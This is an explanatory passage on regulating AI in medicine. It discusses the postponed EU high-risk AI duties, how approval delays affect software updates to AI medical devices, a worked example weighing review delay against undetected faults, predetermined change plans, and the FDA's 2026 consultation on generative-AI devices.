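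None of these high-risk duties applies yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported these dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, people in Europe must rely on older laws, such as those on discrimination, product safety and data protection.

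### Does approval delay fixes too much?

Approval can take more than a year for some AI devices, according to Carvalho (2025), and a manufacturer may need several approvals as its software changes. Meanwhile, patients keep using the older version. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* says that the cost of reassessment often leads European manufacturers to sell models that don't change after release. Strict review of updates can therefore result in models that perform worse over time because nobody updates them.

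Whether review is worth the delay depends largely on how long a bad update would go unnoticed. Suppose a company makes ten updates. Nine would each prevent 10 serious errors a month, and one would cause 50 a month. Reviewing every update for three months delays the nine good ones, which allows 9 × 10 × 3 = 270 errors that they would have prevented. If the review always finds the bad update, it prevents 50 errors for every month that the fault would have stayed hidden. Review therefore prevents more errors than it allows if the fault would otherwise last longer than about five and a half months. An obvious fault that staff would correct within a week does not justify a three-month delay, but harm to a small group could easily go unnoticed for six months.

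Change plans approved in advance avoid much of this trade-off, because the regulator reviews the update procedure once and the manufacturer tests each update. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, warns that without well-designed plans, reviews could delay improvements for patients. But a plan covers only changes that the manufacturer foresaw, and urgent fixes often address unexpected problems.

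In August 2026, FDA asked for comments on another approach for devices that use generative AI, which would accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that FDA's discussion paper is not guidance or policy. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a framework that is too strict or too lax could delay patients' access to useful tools.

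Relying on monitoring makes sense for harms that are common, quick to appear and reversible. It protects a patient much less well if they belong to a small group and their injury takes months to develop, since even a trial with hundreds of thousands of users may miss an increase in such injuries. When an unforeseen fault appears, staff should be able to switch off the affected function or restore an earlier version immediately, without waiting for approval. The replacement can then go through the full tests while the earlier version, whose faults are better known, stays in use.
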